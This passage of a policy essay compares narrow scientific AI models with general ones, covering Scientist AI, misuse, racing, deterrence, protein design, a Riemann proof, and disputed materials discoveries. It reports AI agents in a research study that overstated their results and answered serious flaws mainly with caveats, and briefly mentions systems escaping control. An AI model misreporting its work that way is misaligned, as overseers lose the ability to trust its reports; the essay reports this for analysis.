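Suppose two theories of a new chemical process fit the data equally well, but one takes three more bits to state. The shorter theory is 2³ = 8 times as likely, so the two theories get weights of 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter theory predicts no chance of an explosion and the longer one predicts a 90% chance, the system should estimate the chance of an explosion as 1/9 × 90% = 10%. An ordinary neural network might settle on the shorter theory and report that the process is safe.

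Each question has one correct probability, so the system cannot favour an answer because of the effects that answer would have. Bengio and colleagues also think that researchers could use these probabilities to design experiments without putting a goal-seeking agent in the laboratory. For example, if two theories of a magnet disagree only about what happens when it gets hot, researchers could test them by heating it.

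Nobody can consider every theory, however, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to write. A safe general system therefore remains a research plan, and the working examples of its main component are specialised. A user could also turn a finished Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out its answers.

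For a government that cares about safety, whether a system has goals may matter more than whether it is narrow. Many scientific foundation models are already narrow and have no goals. One example is a model that estimates how tightly a molecule binds to an enzyme. Ministries could keep such a model free of goals by leaving the decisions to chemists.

### Misuse by people

Narrowness gives much less protection against people who want to cause harm. A very capable biology or chemistry model could help them even if it had no goals and could never act alone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that preventing misuse of their proposed Scientist AI would also take security measures, legislation and international treaties.

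Publishing a model makes the problem worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists reasons for caution about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can train them further on dangerous material and remove their safeguards. Developers can't watch for misuse, and nobody can undo the release. Later improvements may also make a model more capable than it was during safety testing.

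This conflicts with the ministry's plan to publish South Korea's six scientific models, which is one of the more attractive things about them. A sensible compromise is to decide case by case. A battery model is probably fine to publish. For hazardous parts of biology, the government could run the model on its own servers and check each user's identity and research purpose, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for systems with dangerous uses.

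Another reply is that narrow tools are hard for novices to use. A binding model produces numbers that mean little to anyone without training, whereas a general model can explain what to do with them. This argument was stronger before general agents could operate specialised tools for their users. An assessment of a narrow model should therefore include what it adds when a capable agent uses it.

### General abilities left over

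A system built for a narrow purpose can still have broad abilities. Fine-tuning a general model on medical questions adds medical knowledge but doesn't necessarily remove anything. The Princeton researchers tested QwQ-Med-3 only on medicine, so their scores don't show how much of its other ability it kept. The breadth of South Korea's cyber model will be just as unclear, and the model will also be trained in the field that Bengio and colleagues most want to exclude.

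Their answer is to train a new model on a limited dataset, or to "distil" one from a general model by teaching it only the general model's skill in the chosen field. A model that has never seen much about human psychology should be bad at manipulating people. Similarly, they want to train Scientist AI from scratch in the long term, which they think would give much stronger guarantees. In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing leading model to act as a safety check.

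Supporters of specialised systems tend to overlook a trade-off between cost and safety. Fine-tuning makes a specialist like QwQ-Med-3 so cheap to build, but the safety argument is weakest for models made this way. Training a small model from scratch on carefully chosen data would strengthen the argument, but would give up much of the saving and perhaps some of the performance.

A ministry could easily check at least part of this by requiring developers to test a model's hacking and persuasion abilities before and after specialisation and report both scores. If the scores barely changed, the ministry should treat the model as a general one for safety purposes.

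### National programmes and racing

Some critics worry more about how national programmes affect one another than about any single system. South Korea, for instance, announced its version of Genesis within three months of the original. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A game-theory model from RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, represents the decision to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived advantage of being first and the perceived risks.

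In those terms, many narrow projects are fairly harmless because being second isn't a disaster. A country that gets a better battery two years late loses some sales. If another country builds a working fusion plant first, everyone else at least learns that it is possible. Bengio and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that states may find it easier to agree on rules for the dangerous systems if they can get many of AI's benefits safely.

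Narrow systems might slow an AI race if they replaced general ones, but so far South Korea and the United States are supporting both. A computer cluster bought for materials science can also train a chatbot. Narrow programmes need an accompanying agreement about general models if the aim is to slow a race.

Narrow military systems could also make a race worse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where nuclear submarines are hiding. Submarines deter a first strike because an enemy can't find them all. A system could find them without any ability in biology, persuasion or literature, and it could make nuclear war more likely even if humans controlled it perfectly.

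### Judging systems by what they can do

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang don't think it matters much whether a system is general. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's head of AI. They point out that AI progress is uneven, so a system might be a national security concern before it can fold clothes. They would base policy on three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help.

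Their test, which looks at ability in hacking, virology and AI research, is a better way to decide which systems need controls than asking whether a system is narrow or general. It would cover a specialised virology model and South Korea's cyber model, if they became good enough, but not a mediocre general chatbot. It fits quite well with Bengio and colleagues' conditions, which also include hacking and AI research. The main difference is virology, which matters more for what people might do with a system than for whether it could escape. None of the three areas covers the submarine problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat separately as a matter of deterrence between states.

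*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state tried to gain permanent dominance through general superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to keep every state from trying. A specialised grid planner or battery model would give rivals little reason for sabotage, which is another modest strategic advantage of narrow systems.

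The threat may not be believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by RAND's Michael Mazarr, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. This seems largely right, but it is an objection to the deterrence plan, not to judging systems by their capabilities.

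### Keeping several options open

In its most detailed strategy paper, published in 2026, RAND advises the United States not to commit to one theory of how AI will develop. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, would have the country invest in AI safety, learn to monitor advanced systems at home and abroad, modernise its security institutions, and help citizens, companies and officials prepare for crises. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in the subject.

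The paper compares seven more committed strategies. Three assume that people and advanced AI can coexist: American dominance, joint development with China, and preparedness through looser coordination. Three try to stop or survive dangerous AI: a global moratorium, an American halt combined with action against foreign programmes, and protected settlements in case everything else fails. The last is to accelerate development and trust markets to produce safety. Clark thinks current American policy mostly follows this last strategy, and compares it to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes.

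Narrow systems would be useful under several of the seven options, although none of the options is to build them instead of general systems. They would be particularly useful under a moratorium, which would apply above specified thresholds. If those thresholds depended on computing power or breadth, work on small scientific models could continue, and a country that already had good ones would lose less by agreeing to the moratorium.

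The strategy depends on five things nobody knows: how close the danger is, whether coexistence is possible, whether states can restrain themselves, whether one state can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. The case for relying on narrow systems alone is strongest if danger is close and restraint works. It is weakest if restraint fails and a decisive lead is possible, because a country with excellent fusion models but no advanced general AI could be powerless against one that had it. A government that is unsure which of these conditions hold has a good reason not to rely on narrow systems alone.

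Other RAND researchers had given similar advice for different reasons. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, look for "no-regret" steps that would make sense under any strategy. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people need a way of life with AI that preserves their agency, and enough international stability to build that way of life. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid an all-out race without slowing its own progress, mainly by becoming harder to hurt.

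Clark emphasises that keeping options open is expensive. One way to do it is to fund both specialised and general models, as South Korea has decided to do, but poorer countries can't afford that. They can still pay for datasets, instruments and reliable ways of checking answers, which would be useful for a narrow model now and for someone else's general model later.

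## The case that general-purpose models get there first

The useful life of a government's narrow model depends on how soon someone else's general model overtakes it. People who expect this soon think that skills carry over between fields, that general models improve too fast for a specialised project to keep its lead, and that AI companies can outspend any public programme.

### Skills, speed and money

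Much of what scientists do isn't specific to their field. A chemist and an engineer both break problems into parts, do mathematics, write code and notice when a result makes no sense. A model can practise these skills on software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then use them in fields where answers are harder to check. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI used its general model to design a small protein that would attach to IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow the fit. Users could also direct its designs in ordinary language.

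*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might accelerate technology, collects the main estimates of how fast AI is improving. Since 2010, developers have multiplied the computing used in the largest training runs by about 4.5 a year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of about 3 a year, and techniques applied after the initial training add roughly another factor of 3. Together, rounded down, these gains are equivalent to having 30 times as much computing every year. Over four years, the length of South Korea's project to build six scientific models, that compounds to 30⁴, or about 800,000 times. The jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 took about as long and was, if anything, larger. It took models from being barely coherent to answering questions on almost any subject.

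These figures are uncertain. The last factor of 3 is an informal estimate by Anthropic, and the computing used for training plausibly grew by anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year between 2022 and 2024. Ability also doesn't rise in proportion to computing. Goldfeder and colleagues, who would replace the goal of general AI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", add that specialised systems improve too, because their builders can concentrate the same advances on one task. But a team has to keep rebuilding its model to benefit from this, so it doesn't help a ministry that pays for one model and publishes it in year four.

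Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By comparison, the Genesis Mission's commitments in July came to a little over $5 billion, much of it not new, and the EU's RAISE has €107 million. Most of the private spending has nothing to do with science, but this helps general-purpose models, because people who want emails and computer code pay for a model that a chemist can then use for a few dollars, while a fusion model can be funded only by people who want it for fusion.

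### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) makes a historical argument for this position in *The Bitter Lesson*. He thinks AI researchers have repeated the same cycle several times. They build their own knowledge of a field into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually someone gets much further with a simpler method that uses far more computing to search through possibilities or learn from data. He attributes this to researchers designing their systems as if the amount of computing available were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper.

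Chess researchers spent years encoding human strategy, but their methods lost out to the enormous searches that beat Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical programs beat those that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinders, but have since replaced nearly all of them with neural networks.

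"The Bitter Lesson" is a good argument for general methods, but the winning systems it describes were specialised. The machine that beat Kasparov had special hardware and played only chess. The case for general-purpose models also assumes that one model trained on everything uses its computing better than many models trained on one thing each. Sutton's examples don't test that assumption, though it may well be right.

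Sutton also grants that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term". His long run is only slightly longer than a typical research project, so that help is of limited use to a ministry with a ten-year plan. But the dispute is about which kind of system arrives first, and a specialised system that became superhuman in 2028 would have done so even if it lost its lead in 2030.

BloombergGPT went through something like Sutton's cycle very quickly. Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced the 50-billion-parameter language model in March 2023. About half of its training text came from Bloomberg's own archive of financial documents. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. When researchers from Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan compared the two later that year, GPT-4 did much better at answering questions about the figures in company reports, even though OpenAI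 hadn't built it for finance. The two models weren't evenly matched, since OpenAI almost certainly spent far more on training. Finance also suits a general model because so much of it is text.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has produced the best evidence for general models so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Let π(*x*) be the number of primes up to *x*. A smooth function called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates this number, and the hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error:

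|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| ≤ *C* √*x* log *x*

for some constant *C* and every *x* from 2 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is wrong by only about 38,000. Mathematicians had checked cases like this for a very long way but couldn't show that the pattern continues forever.

Dupré reported on the day of the release, in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as Lean code rather than as a paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans, but nobody had to read it to know that it was right. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and computer checks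 by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions.

The result does well on the tests for superintelligence in a field. Claude can't have learned the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. Nobody could redefine the problem afterwards, because Riemann had fixed it in 1859. Many of the best mathematicians of the past 160 years had worked on the problem. But one theorem doesn't establish that Claude far exceeds experts throughout mathematics, and Claude had help from an expert, Alpöge, who guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

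AlphaProof, the specialised prover that was trained against the same verifier, is best known for solving Olympiad problems, which are far easier. The Riemann proof may not be an isolated case. Dupré mentions that OpenAI announced in September that one of its advanced models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though a dispute about credit followed.

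### Protein design with GPT-6

Proteins are a harder test, because results have to be checked in a laboratory and specialised models have dominated the field since AlphaFold. On 24 November OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, in which its general models designed proteins through reasoning and code.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied an amino acid sequence for each shape and helped choose which candidates to make. Onava, a protein company, tested 322 candidates and found signs of binding in 35, or 10.9%. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report, lists the 35 by target: 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. Over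 half came from one target, so a different set of targets could have changed the rate considerably.

凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. The two groups used different targets, so the comparison is loose. It is still the nearest thing to a direct laboratory comparison of the two kinds of model, and the older, specialised one did better.

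The second experiment had much higher success rates because GPT-6.2 had an easier task, rewriting parts of proteins that already bound their targets. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. Of another 272 fragments from five antibody drugs, 179 still bound.

OpenAI's models look stronger in the tests it also ran on a computer. MotifBench tests whether a model can design a whole protein around a given fragment. OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. In docking, which means predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, GPT-6.2 was right about 93% of the time, against 50% for a specialised model called DiffDock-L. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, up from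 0.41 for the earlier GPT-5.6, which is a small example of a general model getting better at biology between releases.

However, RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and has a newer successor, RFdiffusion3, so beating the original doesn't show that GPT-6 is ahead of today's specialised models. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. And binding to its target is only the first thing a drug has to do, since it must also avoid binding to anything else, remain stable, have the intended effect and be safe.

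The subtitle of OpenAI's preprint, "Beyond Specialized Models", seems premature because, according to 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026), the screening of the protein designs used the specialised models Boltz-2 and ESMFold2.

### How a general model learns biology

A general model might do well on proteins because it reasons well, or because its developer trained it on the same data as the specialised models. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (2026), Xinming Tu tried to find out which. Tu gave several models the start of a little-studied bacterial protein and asked for the next amino acid. A famous protein would not have worked, because its sequence would appear in ordinary text.

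Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could do it. They failed when Tu shuffled the sequences, so they must have learned real patterns in proteins. Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model in the test, including the strongest, ProGen3-3B. The Claude models also succeeded with 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models were trained, and that had no close relatives among earlier proteins. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained the models on large numbers of protein sequences. GPT-6.2 showed no sign of such training.

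Anthropic appears to have added a specialist model's training data to a general model's, and the result beat the open specialist models at their own task. This undermines the claim that developers of general models can't gain the advantages of specialising. OpenAI had already learned how well such data can work by training a separate protein model, GPT-4b micro. It reports in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do.

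But if general models win by absorbing specialised data, they may be worse at new problems than their scores suggest. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's fold as a human expert would. He used stricter controls than usual, checked the model's reasoning for signs that it was relying on memory, and concluded that it was. If he is right, general models should do worst on proteins unlike any already known, which are often the ones researchers most need help with.

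### Where specialised models still lead

GPT-6 is still weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, as OpenAI admits. Ouyang mentions an independent benchmark in which leading general models beat the best automated methods from early rounds of CASP, the prediction contest. That is real progress for models not designed for the task, but CASP began in 1994, and AlphaFold, which had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020, has made those early methods obsolete. The gap between general models and AlphaFold fits a wider weakness. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed reasoning about physical space among the things general models did badly.

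In weather forecasting, specialised models have mostly competed with conventional software. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, was trained on 40 years of weather data and produces a range of possible forecasts for the next 15 days. The European weather centre's main ensemble forecast solves physical equations on a supercomputer, and GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In materials science, Matbench Discovery tests whether models can predict which crystals will be stable. The best entrants in results from 2025 were networks trained on simulations of atoms, which scored up to 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

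Those comparisons are evidence that specialised systems beat older methods, but neither included a general-purpose model, so they don't show how GPT-6 or Claude would do. A general model would start at a disadvantage, because a single snapshot of the atmosphere can contain tens of millions of numbers and language models don't normally handle inputs like that. The obvious way for Claude to forecast the weather is to run GenCast or a similar system.

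OpenAI itself still sees a use for specialising. In April 2026 it launched a life sciences model, described in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*. The model scored 0.751 on BixBench, a bioinformatics test, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. The general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 0.732, according to a summary on prg-sh.pages.dev (2026). On LABBench2, which covers reading scientific papers and planning experiments, Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks. These leads are so small that the next general model could easily erase them. OpenAI avoided this problem by updating Rosalind with the coding and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5, as *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* explains.

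### General agents and open-ended research

Proving a known conjecture and deciding what is worth investigating are different abilities. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested the second in AI research. They found two groups with unpublished papers, asked them for their main research questions, and gave each question to an AI agent running on a leading general model. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

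The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and made no major changes to their plans after that. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

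Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. But Epoch AI, a research group, got a similar result with a more measurable task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

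This is a serious problem for anyone who expects general agents to run whole research programmes soon. But it does little to support specialising. A model of protein binding or plasma can't choose a research question at all, so the alternative to a general agent for this work is a human scientist.

### Data and verifiers

The table sorts these comparisons by the kind of data involved and by how anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

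| Task | Data | How to check an answer | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Proof | Lean, automatically | General model with an expert |
| Questions about company reports, 2023 | Text and figures | Known answers | General model |
| Bioinformatics questions | Text and data | Known answers | General model adapted to biology, narrowly |
| Open-ended AI research | Text, code and experiments | Expert judgement | Human researchers |
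| Predicting the next amino acid | Measured sequences | Known answers | General model trained on sequences |
| Docking small molecules | Measured structures | Known answers | General model |
| Building a protein around a fragment | Measured structures | Software | OpenAI's internal general model |
| Designing proteins that bind | Measured structures | Laboratory test | Specialised model, on different targets |
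| Full protein structure from sequence | Measured structures | Laboratory measurement | Specialised model |
| Weather forecasts | Measurements | Later weather | Specialised model, against physics software only |
| Crystal stability | Simulations | Further simulation | Specialised models, with no general entrant |

General models tend to succeed where results are easy to check, and this is a better guide to their success than whether a task involves text and proof or measurement and simulation. They did well at docking and amino acids but failed at AI research, even though they handle text and code best. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a similar pattern for AI as a whole, with faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

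The type of data still matters because it determines who has a head start. Every leading general model is trained on mathematics and computer code, but protein structures and plasma readings are included only if a developer has sought them out. Tu's results suggest that a specialised model's lead in a field with large public datasets can disappear as soon as an AI company decides the field is worth the effort. Weather has decades of public data, and forecasts can be checked daily at no charge, so specialised forecasters may owe some of their lead to AI companies' lack of interest. A laboratory's lead is much safer when it depends on private measurements of its own reactor.

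### When the general model uses the specialised one

Three months before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had got better laboratory results using a different approach. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, roughly two to three times OpenAI's rate.

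Claude did this by running other people's specialised models. One kind of tool, such as RFdiffusion3, generates a protein shape that might fit the target. Another, such as ProteinMPNN, finds amino acid sequences that should fold into that shape. A third, such as ESMFold2, predicts the structure the sequence will form and how well it will attach to the target. Claude chose among the tools, compared their scores and decided which designs to send to Adaptyv, the company that made and tested them.

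According to Adaptyv's figures, quoted by Wilke (2026) in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs bound their targets, and 95% of all the designs could be produced in the laboratory. This production rate matched the best rates from a competition that hundreds of expert designers had entered.

Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude's real contribution was running these tools from instructions in ordinary language, which opens the work to people who aren't protein designers. But the instructions in this case came from protein designers. Anthropic's prompt was about 30,000 tokens long and covered which tools to use, when to use them, what tends to go wrong and which scores to trust. The run also used 12,500 H100 GPU-hours.

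Wilke wanted to know how Claude could beat the experts with the experts' own tools. Two days later, in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, he gave an answer from Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer. Claude's pipeline scored its designs with ESMFold2, a free model from the research organisation Biohub that was only a few months old and that few human designers had started using. Claude didn't discover the model itself, since Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt to use it. On this account, a specialised model and a well-informed human deserve most of the credit for the high success rate.

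General models can also improve specialised ones. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic reports that a general research model rewrote the code of more than 30 open biology models in under four weeks and made them about four times faster on average. On the same page, Anthropic announces a design competition with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 proteins, so at least one AI company has begun to pay for new measurements.

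Hybrids make it hard for either side to win the argument, because both kinds of model contribute to the results. A government can more usefully ask what each part would cost to replace. Several companies sell general models that can run a set of tools, so if only one laboratory has the data behind the crucial tool, it makes more sense to spend the money on that tool.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

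Most published comparisons favour one side, sometimes unintentionally. Differences in computing budget are the easiest to correct. Claude was allowed to spend up to $10,000 per target on GPU time, and a specialised pipeline with the same budget could generate and screen many more candidates than usual. Training costs are harder to handle, because a laboratory choosing which system to use can ignore the money AI companies have already spent, but a government choosing which system to build can't.

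Neither model should have seen the answers before the test, either. Testing on proteins that became public after the models were trained, as Tu did, is a good way to ensure this. The models should also have the same data on the subject being tested if the aim is to learn whether breadth itself helps. Researchers could train one model on protein data alone and another on the same protein data plus everything else, then compare how well they work on proteins.

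Tools and expert help need the same treatment. A general model that calls ESMFold2 is getting help from a specialised model, and one that follows a 30,000-token prompt is drawing on an expert's experience. Claude also had expert help from Alpöge's guidance, though nobody has measured how much of it Claude needed.

For proteins, a fair test would be affordable. Organisers could pick ten targets for which nobody has published a binder, and have four entrants design 100 proteins for each:

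- a general model with ordinary programming tools but no specialised models
- specialised models that run from a fixed script
- the same general model with those specialised models
- human experts with those specialised models

All four would get the same GPU time and the same written advice, and the laboratory wouldn't know who had designed what. The specialised models would be adding little if the general model did as well without them, and the general model would be adding little if the fixed script did as well as the combination. The human experts' results would show whether any of the machines was superhuman.

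## What specialised systems have discovered so far

A specialised system could win every contest with a general one and still have discovered nothing, because a contest only ranks the entrants. Developers use the word "discovery" for anything from a good test score to a medicine that works, so it helps to sort their claims on a ladder of evidence:

1. Benchmark score: the system answers questions whose answers somebody already knows.
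2. Prediction: it names something nobody has observed, such as a crystal that ought to exist.
3. Laboratory confirmation: someone makes or measures the thing and finds what the system predicted. For a medical tool, the equivalent is a trial on patients.
4. Independent replication: a separate team gets the same result.
5. Practical use: doctors, engineers or manufacturers rely on the result, and it does what they need.

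The strongest evidence of a system's scientific value is routine use by scientists, and AlphaFold has had that for years because biologists rely on its predictions. Generic benchmark scores are the weakest evidence, and even funders give them little weight. In slides for applicants seeking Genesis Mission funds, LLNL, one of the US Energy Department's weapons laboratories, warns that a generic benchmark score without a measure of scientific outcome won't win.

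Speed is also poor evidence of discovery. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 AI-run research systems and recommended that operators count actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. A faster robot performs more actions but may not produce more confirmed claims.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

The largest claim of discovery by any specialised system came from Google DeepMind in November 2023. Its GNoME system (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that the company called stable.

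A crystal is thermodynamically stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by separating into a mixture of other compounds. The stable compounds for a given set of elements form a boundary called the convex hull. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME searched for new stable crystals. A program generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated each one's energy. The researchers then checked the promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a standard but slow quantum calculation, and added the results to the network's training data.

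After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network picked passed the DFT check, up from less than 6% at the start. A DFT calculation is still a prediction, however, and nobody had yet made any of the materials.

The best evidence for GNoME's predictions came from other laboratories. Its starting data ended in March 2021, and experimenters working independently made 736 crystals that matched its predicted structures. This was close to a blind test, and it shows that many of the predictions are sound. GNoME can't be credited with discovering those 736 crystals, because the experimenters found them without its help. The matches also don't give a success rate, since hardly anyone had tried to make the other crystals it predicted.

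Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. They picked ten entries at random from the stable set and matched each to a known crystal structure, usually a more symmetrical one. By their count, about 41,700 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements that are mostly impractical to work with. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another entry contains loose fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does.

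Their most serious complaint concerns disorder. Dysprosium and holmium are neighbouring metals with nearly identical atoms, so in a hot furnace they spread at random over the same positions in a crystal. DFT treats the crystal as if it were at absolute zero, where each metal can have its own positions, and the result looks like a new compound. If this happened often, GNoME's list should contain far too many crystals of low symmetry, and it does. The four most common symmetry types in the list, covering about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types of known crystal, only one lacks it, and that type accounts for about 1% of known crystals. Ten entries are a tiny sample, but the symmetry count covers the whole list and is hard to dismiss.

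DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. Cheetham and Seshadri weren't hostile to the method, and found it impressive that GNoME could propose new compositions within a complicated family of alloys. Aykol (2024), in slides for Google DeepMind, cites chemists who used GNoME's stability predictions and two public databases to help make new four-element chlorides. This is a real result, but a handful of chlorides is far fewer than 380,000 materials.

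### The A-Lab dispute

At the same time as DeepMind's announcement, the A-Lab, Berkeley's autonomous laboratory, reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The result appeared to show that robots could turn such predictions into real substances. The robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. Software then assessed whether the target compound was present and changed the recipe if it wasn't. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's data.

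Leeman, Liu and colleagues, chemists in Princeton and London, checked the results compound by compound in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which the elements had mixed, a problem that also affects GNoME's list. The A-Lab's software had fitted the predicted, orderly structure to the X-ray pattern without properly testing whether a known, disordered one would fit just as well. The chemists compared this to looking only for evidence that confirms a hypothesis. They also admired parts of the work, including the robots and the AI's choice of recipes.

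Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the compounds, according to Chemistry World. The formal response took about two years. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other X-ray patterns by hand. They concluded that the platform had been right in 36 of its 40 remaining successes, or 36 of 57 targets, and that the other four were inconclusive.

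The two sides still count successes differently, because the Berkeley team accepts a partly disordered version of a target and the critics don't. On discovery, the critics have the better case. An independent check, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials*, automatically found close matches among known crystals for all 43 compounds that the A-Lab had reported (two more came from runs with human help). The check took a few seconds, so the Berkeley team could have run something like it before publishing. The A-Lab did confirm that a robot can plan and carry out the synthesis of a chosen compound, which is useful even when somebody has made the compound before.

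Belova and colleagues nevertheless offer the A-Lab as their concrete example of how domain-specific superintelligence could speed up discovery. They use the corrected figure of 36, but still describe the laboratory as discovering new materials.

### What laboratories have made since

The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). People still deal with jammed racks and spilled samples, and they set the direction of the research.

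In a newer version of the laboratory, the robots work inside a sealed glovebox because the materials react with air. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, used it to look for solids that conduct lithium ions and could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. The laboratory made and tested 352 samples. Of the first 75 that AI agents proposed, one (1.33%) was both reasonably pure and reasonably conductive, compared with four (5.33%) of the last 75.

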